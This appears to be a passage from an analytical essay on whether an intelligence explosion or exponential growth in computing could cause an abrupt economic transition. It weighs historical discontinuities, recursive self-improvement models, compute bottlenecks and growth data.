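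Some jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was about as fast as an ocean liner, but could fly only hundreds of feet. Aircraft speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't change until an aircraft could fly the whole way. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. A ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so it was bound to break the record by a wide margin, and anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

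The telegraph already worked on land, and crossing the Atlantic mostly took money and persistence. Between 1857 and 1866, the businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts to lay a cable, and he kept raising funds after the early failures. Grace suspects he made the cable arrive years earlier without greatly changing the size of the jump, much as the Manhattan Project did for the bomb.

Jumps are also more common in measures that few people are trying to improve. The Paris Gun set an altitude record by firing shells about 25 miles into the air, but the German army built it to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy and a small payload. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and its owners never filled its holds. AI Impacts found an average of two large jumps in each trend that tracked a useful feature of a product, such as a ship's size, compared with 0.3 in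 the other trends. The three trends meant to capture overall value for money had none, though that is a small sample and value for money is hard to measure. When many people are working to improve something, they probably make most of the available gains gradually.

### Selection and the choice of measure

About a third of the 38 trends contained a large, robust jump, but the researchers looked for trends likely to contain one, so the share among all technologies may be lower. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had seen a big jump, and guessed that about four (8 percent) would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust one. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps.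 Both studies suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

Whether a technology appears to jump can depend on the measure chosen. The record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* is for a 140-character message. The 1858 cable, which failed within weeks, took about 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) instead multiplies the data transmission rate by the distance covered, and finds no jump of even ten years' progress. That page contains known errors, but AI Impacts thinks they don't affect this conclusion.

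The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially before the Great Eastern, and its 400-year jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years when measured against a hyperbolic trend. A commenter on Sempere's post questioned whether smooth trends mean much to anyone outside the field. Shipbuilders may have seen steady progress, but the arrival of large foreign ships was abrupt for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns.

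### Jumps without faster economic growth

A jump in one measure is different from a lasting rise in its growth rate, although the two often occur together. AI Impacts found sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of its trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. After the printing press arrived in Europe, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, but there was no robust jump.

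Even a lasting increase in one technology's rate of progress doesn't necessarily speed up economic growth. Suppose one invention raises total output by 5 percent once, and another raises annual growth from 2 to 3 percent. After about five years, the second has increased output more than the first, and after 70 years it has made the economy nearly twice as large as it would have been without it. To keep raising the growth rate, a technology has to help produce more of whatever made the growth possible, as a larger population produced more inventors in Kremer's model.

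None of the ten events started a strong loop of this kind. A nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop, since neutrons release more neutrons, but it ends in a tiny fraction of a second when the bomb blows itself apart, and the explosion doesn't build another uranium plant. Faster messages helped merchants, and some of their profits may have paid for more cables, but the telegraph could not replace the workers and materials needed to make cables. Each better superconductor did little to help anyone find the next one.

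None of these jumps required superintelligence, and eight of the ten happened before general-purpose electronic computers existed. They show that people of ordinary ability can make extremely abrupt progress on one measure, but are little evidence that people could make the whole economy grow as abruptly.

### Strategic change without growth

Output may be the wrong measure for a weapon. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, argued that air defences had a chance of keeping pace with attackers before the atomic bomb. If defenders shot down nine bombers in ten, an attacker using ordinary bombs would soon run out of aircraft, but with atomic bombs the one that got through could destroy a city. *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025) quotes the physicist Niels Bohr telling a friend in 1948 that the new situation "cannot be resolved by war".

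This is a good reason not to treat growth as the only sign of transformative change. But the bomb mainly changed war and relations between the great powers, which is why Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call it only narrowly transformative. A large nuclear war would have had much broader effects and could have destroyed much of the world's industry within days, but growth figures would not have shown that danger beforehand.

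## The intelligence explosion: superintelligence as the driver

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds up because AI improves AI. An AI system might design a better AI system, and if the new system is also a better designer, the process becomes a feedback loop. Nuclear weapons had no such loop, because a bomb cannot design a better bomb. The intelligence explosion is the best-known reason for expecting superintelligence to cause a sharp transition, and the argument for it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good.

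### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought the first such machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. His central passage, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and then rebuilds, has four steps:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
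2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

In Good's scenario, the explosion begins only after people have built a superintelligence. Good thought they would first have to understand the brain or human thought better, and he proposed a theory of how the brain works to help with that.

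Chalmers's argument starts with human-level AI and reaches superintelligence only in its last step. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops this.

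Chalmers argues for the last step by supposing that people design a machine, M, that is more intelligent than any of them. M would be a better designer than people are, so it could design something more intelligent than any machine people can design. Since M is itself a machine people can design, M could design a machine more intelligent than M, and the same reasoning applies to each successor.

This shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much or how quickly. If the first successor is 10 percent better than M, the next 5 percent better again, then 2.5 percent and so on, no machine in the series is ever more than about 21 percent better than M. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Good also needed to assume that the improvements don't shrink or slow down too quickly.

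Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose human-level AI designs computer chips, and chip speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, but the designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and the whole series ends within four years. Each step needs faster chips, so this argument fails if compute stops growing, but an intelligence explosion might not need faster chips.

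### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or a large network might do so together with its users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. The fourth route is biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge made the first three depend on better computer hardware, and he relied on the steady hardware trend when he predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He conceded that a mind could in principle run slowly on a weak computer. But he expected developers to make many false starts, so they would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain before they found software that worked. Nobody knew how much hardware they would need. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within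 a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

Chalmers thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He and Vinge were both discussing how to build the first machine that could start an intelligence explosion, so Vinge's reliance on hardware progress doesn't settle whether the self-improvement loop needs more compute once it is running.

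### Better researchers and harder problems

The usual objection to Good is that improvements get harder to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because research spending grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

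Thorstad thinks the growth that advocates expect is extraordinary, and that they need correspondingly strong evidence for it. In one model he takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Even exponential growth that doubled intelligence every two years would take about twenty years to increase it a thousandfold.

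The chip example doesn't refute an intelligence explosion, though. Chip research needed more and more human researchers, which better chips did not supply, but better AI would supply more research effort by itself. An intelligence explosion depends on whether that effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

### A condition for runaway growth

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this into a condition that researchers could in principle measure. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, better algorithms raised efficiency 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

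Their loop has two links. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same training compute, and more capable AI finds further improvements sooner. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the two. If 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.8 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

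Existing algorithms also affect discovery directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find. Adding this direct effect gives the total elasticity:

total = direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to discovery).

If the direct effect is 0.3, the total in this example is 0.7. When algorithms are 1 percent better, researchers add 0.7 percent more improvement each month than before. They would need to add 1 percent more to keep the percentage growth rate steady, so the rate falls. At a total of 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate rises. The table shows how the total affects doubling times if the first doubling takes a year.

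| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Real elasticities change as research advances, so a total above one today may not stay there.

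Cunningham and colleagues call the bottom row "self-sustaining acceleration" because it needs no growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. The direct effect alone is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, and historical estimates for AI algorithms are also below one, so self-sustaining acceleration depends on the loop through AI capabilities. Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee it, because the total could still be 0.7 if AI did every research task as cheaply as people do.

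### The 15 percent threshold

To estimate how close the loop is to running away, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three numbers, whose product must exceed one.

The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. For the third, how much better algorithms add to capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to that score, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. The condition is then

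1 × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from one to the other made its research 15 percent more productive.

No study measures that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the staff would have reported roughly a ninefold gain.

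The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true number below 9 percent. But the threshold is also uncertain. The calibration uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an alternative of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold in their formula roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough for a runaway. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, the threshold moves back up.

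An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If productivity had risen from two to four times its old level over just the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is therefore weak evidence that no runaway is under way, and is of little use for predicting next year.

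### What AI already contributes to AI research

The companies' other figures, collected by Cunningham and colleagues, are clearer evidence of heavy AI use in research than of faster progress. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code measure volume, and engineers who can produce them easily have less reason to be concise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started below 1 percent. The company evidently finds the work worth paying for, but the figure measures an input to research rather than its results.

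Surveys outside the leading companies show smaller gains. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. Gains on one kind of task shrink when averaged over a whole job. If coding takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the other 60 percent still takes as long as before, so the researcher finishes only about 1.4 times as much.

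A fully automated laboratory would need research judgement. Favaro and Clark compared human researchers' decisions with Claude's. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the 2025 Claude models. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Four attempts at fully autonomous research showed weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

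Forecasts vary as widely as the measurements. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These forecasts cover different events, since a system could build its successor without tripling the rate of progress.

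### Faster progress without a runaway

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. On the rough figures above, its strength is 9 ÷ 15 = 0.6. Each 1 percent of progress that comes from more researchers or more compute then leads to a further 0.6 percent through better AI, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

With a loop of strength s below one, progress settles at 1/(1 − s) times the rate it would have without the loop. A strength of 0.6 gives 2.5 times that rate, 0.8 gives five times and 0.9 gives ten. A loop with a strength slightly below one may look much like a runaway for years.

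Some of this multiplier may already be part of the recent trend. If the loop has been running at 0.6 for long enough, raising it to 0.8 only doubles the present rate. Below the threshold, the multiplier acts on growth in the other inputs, so if compute and the number of researchers both stop growing, progress gradually slows towards zero. The number of AI researchers cannot triple every year for long, so most of the growth needed for fast progress would have to come from compute.

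Full automation of AI research could speed up progress further because AI researchers, unlike human ones, multiply as compute grows. Suppose that software progress depends equally on research labour and compute for experiments, and that both have been growing at the same rate. After automation, more compute allows both more and cleverer AI researchers, so the labour input grows twice as fast, even before software improves. The combined input then grows 1.5 times as fast as before. If the feedback loop from better software to faster research has a strength of two-thirds, it triples this growth, making software progress 4.5 times as fast as before. If software and training compute had contributed equally to AI progress, overall progress would be 2.75 times as fast, without runaway acceleration.

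The example assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate, but growth may have slowed by the time AI research is fully automated. If compute growth has halved, overall progress is less than 1.4 times as fast. Automation will probably also arrive in stages, with earlier systems making the easiest discoveries, so the final step would look smaller to people at the time than a comparison with unaided human researchers suggests. And if AI gains deep new skills only when developers (human or AI) train a new model, research that requires a long series of new insights will advance only as fast as they can release new models, however quickly each model thinks.

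### Whether experiments limit the loop

In a software-only intelligence explosion, better algorithms would drive runaway progress without any growth in compute. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the evidence on past software progress makes one possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

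The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which use compute. A million AI researchers without enough compute for their experiments may not achieve much more than a thousand. Epoch AI made this argument with an economic model in a post. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the post and responds to it.

The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above one, extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit. Below one, a shortage of compute limits output however much labour is available. Epoch noted that American manufacturing has an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital, and argued that a similar figure for AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

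Forethought, a research organisation, calculated the maximum speed-up that such elasticities imply. Its formula gives labour, L, and compute, K, equal weight:

speed = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The parameter ρ (rho) is negative when the elasticity of substitution is below one. In that case, if compute stays at K = 1 while labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

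| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

The result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other and is very hard to estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two probably replace each other easily. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough to allow a software-only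 explosion if research returns are also high enough.

But the largest models grew too, so an experiment at close to full scale became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

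Both estimates rest on 27 observations and much guesswork. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results would not change, but if it changed over the decade, either estimate could be badly wrong. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence on both sides weaker than most people realise.

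Forethought's best reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so both inputs to research grow. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and those don't need less compute if the frontier moves up as well. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

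Forethought also objects to using figures from studies of factories. Those studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also account for extra workers but not for cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and their median answer was six times.

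Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion almost unaffected. This guess relies on an intuition that unlimited superhuman researchers must be able to speed up software more than tenfold, or probably thirtyfold, on today's chips. The sceptics dispute something close to this intuition. Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

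Compute could also limit training, even if experiments required none. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. In an extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but only until efficiency reaches the same level as compute. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and further gains in efficiency add nothing. Researchers may have found so many improvements that depend on scale only because they had growing compute to exploit. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

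A software-only explosion is therefore possible but unproven, and it might stop well before superintelligence. The evidence better supports a limited burst of progress on fixed hardware than runaway progress that continues indefinitely.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI improved its own algorithms at an accelerating rate, little might change outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Algorithmic progress can accelerate through the narrow capabilities alone. AI could therefore become extraordinarily good at coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly, yet remain mediocre at running a hospital.

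For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them. They might not if, for example, AI lacked data on practical tasks that computers can't generate or score. But a narrow system might discover how models can learn efficiently from experience, and its progress would then quickly extend to broad capabilities.

A similar limit applies within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls only by half, so efficiency at most doubles. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that stop when the easy improvements run out.

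Runaway improvement in a narrow set of abilities would not produce superintelligence, which has to be broad. It would count as transformative change only if those abilities were enough to transform the wider economy.

### Whether superintelligence starts the loop

I. J. Good's argument begins with superintelligence, but the later models don't need to start there. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop runs away when its strength exceeds one. That could happen while people still do part of the research, with AI better than them at some tasks and worse at others. Superintelligence would then result from the explosion, if the explosion went far enough and the gains were broad.

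The loop might run even if no AI were more intelligent than the best humans. Whitfill and Wu model AI researchers that match human ones. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency turns one million AI researchers into a hundred million of the same ability. Their model needs a separate assumption for the AIs to become more intelligent. The cap on intelligence would still slow the loop, because a hundred million researchers duplicate one another's work and may never have the ideas that a more intelligent researcher would.

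An intelligence explosion can therefore start without superintelligence, though the most extreme versions may require it. The explosion also does not need growing compute if the loop is above the threshold, because a large enough fixed stock of chips could sustain the acceleration until another input, such as experiments, became the limit. Below the threshold, AI would still speed up AI research, but progress would slow whenever compute stopped growing.

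## Exponential growth in computing as the driver

An older argument for a sharp transition is based on hardware instead of self-improving software. On this view, computing power per dollar grows exponentially, so a cheap computer will eventually match the human brain, and machine intelligence will follow. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in *Mind Children* (1988), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

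### Dating machine intelligence by the price of computing

Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because computer programs could already do similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated that matching a retina takes about a billion operations a second, and scaled this up to 10 trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. Extending the trend in computing prices, he expected supercomputers to reach this speed by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2030.

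Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by around 2020. He didn't think hardware was enough without knowledge of how intelligence works, which he expected researchers to gain from brain scans by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. He set the singularity at 2045, when he thought machines would have about a billion times the power of all human brains combined.

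Kurzweil justified extending the trend that far with a "law of accelerating returns". Each computing technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and the slowdown gives people a reason to develop a replacement. Electromechanical machines gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected another technology, perhaps carbon nanotubes, to replace integrated circuits around 2020. Better computers also attract more money for research, so the growth rate rises.

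This growth is faster than exponential but not hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as doubly exponential, which means the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. A quantity that goes from 10 to 100 in 20 years reaches 10,000 after 40 years and 100 million after 60. Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date, but doubly exponential growth stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

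Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the gaps between them shrinking steadily towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the milestones to suit his theory. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales for both. If someone picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago, the gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which form a straight line on the chart even if history never sped up. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from other sources, which showed a similar pattern. But anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than remote ones will tend to produce that pattern.

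The predicted dates also depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses 10¹⁸ operations a second, 100,000 times Moravec's figure. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the higher estimate makes the predicted date 25 years later. Nordhaus estimates that a desktop computer of the time could perform about 10¹³ operations a second, which is a thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain but equal to Moravec's. By Moravec's measure, powerful enough hardware was available more than a decade early, but nobody had software that could make it think like a person.

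Later progress supports part of the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). GPT-2 wrote grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with better algorithms and about 10,000 times as much compute. Once researchers had a method that could use more compute, adding it greatly improved the models.

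### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed a more careful version of the argument in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much it takes to run a brain. One of her reference points is a human upbringing, in which a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, does 10²⁴ in total. At the other extreme, she estimated that evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations to produce human brains. Her estimates based on how neural networks learn mostly fall between the two.

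Cotra then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms, and the amount a developer would pay for one training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable when a developer would pay for a run of the required size. Her median date was about 2050. In a 2022 update she moved it up to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

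Cotra's lowest reference point, the computation a human brain performs while growing up, has already proved too low for current methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times that amount, yet GPT-4 could not do most human jobs. Brain-scale computation is therefore not enough without algorithms that learn as efficiently as a brain.

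### Cheap computing and steady economic growth

If cheap computing alone could transform the economy, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Over the same period, income per person in the United States kept growing at close to 2 percent a year.

Nordhaus explains this by asking how easily information can replace everything else. Production also takes labour, energy and materials, and people can't eat software. His model has two inputs, capital that computing keeps improving and labour that grows slowly:

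growth of output = s × (growth of capital + improvement of capital) + (1 − s) × growth of labour.

Here s is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, which equals capital's share of income in a competitive economy. If capital grows by 5 percent a year and improves by 10 percent, while labour grows by 1 percent, output grows by 5.2 percent when s is 0.3 and by 12.2 percent when s is 0.8.

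If capital replaces labour easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1), capital's share of income rises towards 1 and growth accelerates, because machines can produce more machines without being held back by slow growth in labour. If capital replaces labour poorly, its share falls towards 0 and labour limits output however cheap computing gets. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise explosively, by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

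Nordhaus then looked for six signs of such an acceleration in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Elasticity close to 1, too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
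| Capital is growing faster than output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though not for computer equipment recently | Positive |
| Official figures hide rapid gains from computing | No broad acceleration in other industries | Negative |

He counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. When he extended the two positive trends, a singularity was still a century or more away, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the same conclusion from his 2021 version. Consumer spending also suggested that a singularity was not near. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those with the fastest-falling prices came to make up a slightly smaller share of the total, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

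The tests are better at showing what cheap computing had done by 2015 than at predicting the effects of AI. AI that could do whole jobs would make it easier for capital to replace labour, and data from before such AI existed can't measure that. A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, also objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of recent data and strong assumptions about technological change. The commenter still counted the tests as evidence against an early singularity. Periods of slow growth tend to persist, so the commenter thought the recent one could delay Roodman's projected explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

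Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six signs. Other recent figures for the United States show no clear acceleration. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts productivity growth at about 1.9 percent in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. It also cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of output growth in the first half of that year. This growth came from building computers and is weak evidence of how much they will later add to output.

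AI may be raising productivity in some industries. The economist Stephen Brown concluded that it was contributing heavily, since information and communication companies had raised output while cutting staff (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that output per hour can also rise when companies shed surplus workers after a downturn. Across the whole economy, hours worked grew more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed.

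### The research behind Moore's law

The fall in computing prices was itself expensive to sustain. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, chip makers kept up this pace by doubling their research effort roughly every ten years, which offset the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

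Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase. By a rough calculation, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen only about a thousandfold, and by 2014 each doubling would have taken nearly eight years. This assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and that each doubling of transistor counts makes a researcher about 13 percent less productive, the rate that gives an eighteen-fold fall in productivity over the whole period.

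The chip industry's record fits the view that economic growth sustained exponential progress in computing by funding more and more research and creating enough demand for chips to make that research worthwhile. Kurzweil's law instead describes this progress as self-sustaining. Cheaper computers may have helped the economy grow, but not by enough to supply the extra researchers on their own. Because growth in computing was partly a result of economic growth, it is a poor candidate for an independent cause of a sharp transition.

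### How fast compute is growing

Falling chip prices also account for only part of the growth in compute for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse collected these growth rates in early 2025.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar of new AI chips | 1.35 times |
| Total computing power of installed Nvidia chips | 2.3 times |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4.5 times |

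As chips get cheaper, the compute a fixed budget can buy grows 1.35 times a year, which doubles it in a little over two years. The rest of the growth in installed computing power, a factor of about 1.7 a year, comes mainly from buying more chips. The largest training runs have grown almost twice as fast per year as the stock of chips, so each has used a growing share of the world's supply. Once a few runs occupy most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as the stock does.

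Spending has limits too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investments in 2022. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that all but Oracle planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion that year, 77 percent more than in 2025. At that growth rate, their spending would exceed the current annual output of the United States, roughly $30 trillion, within seven years. Spending growth must therefore slow by the early 2030s, unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

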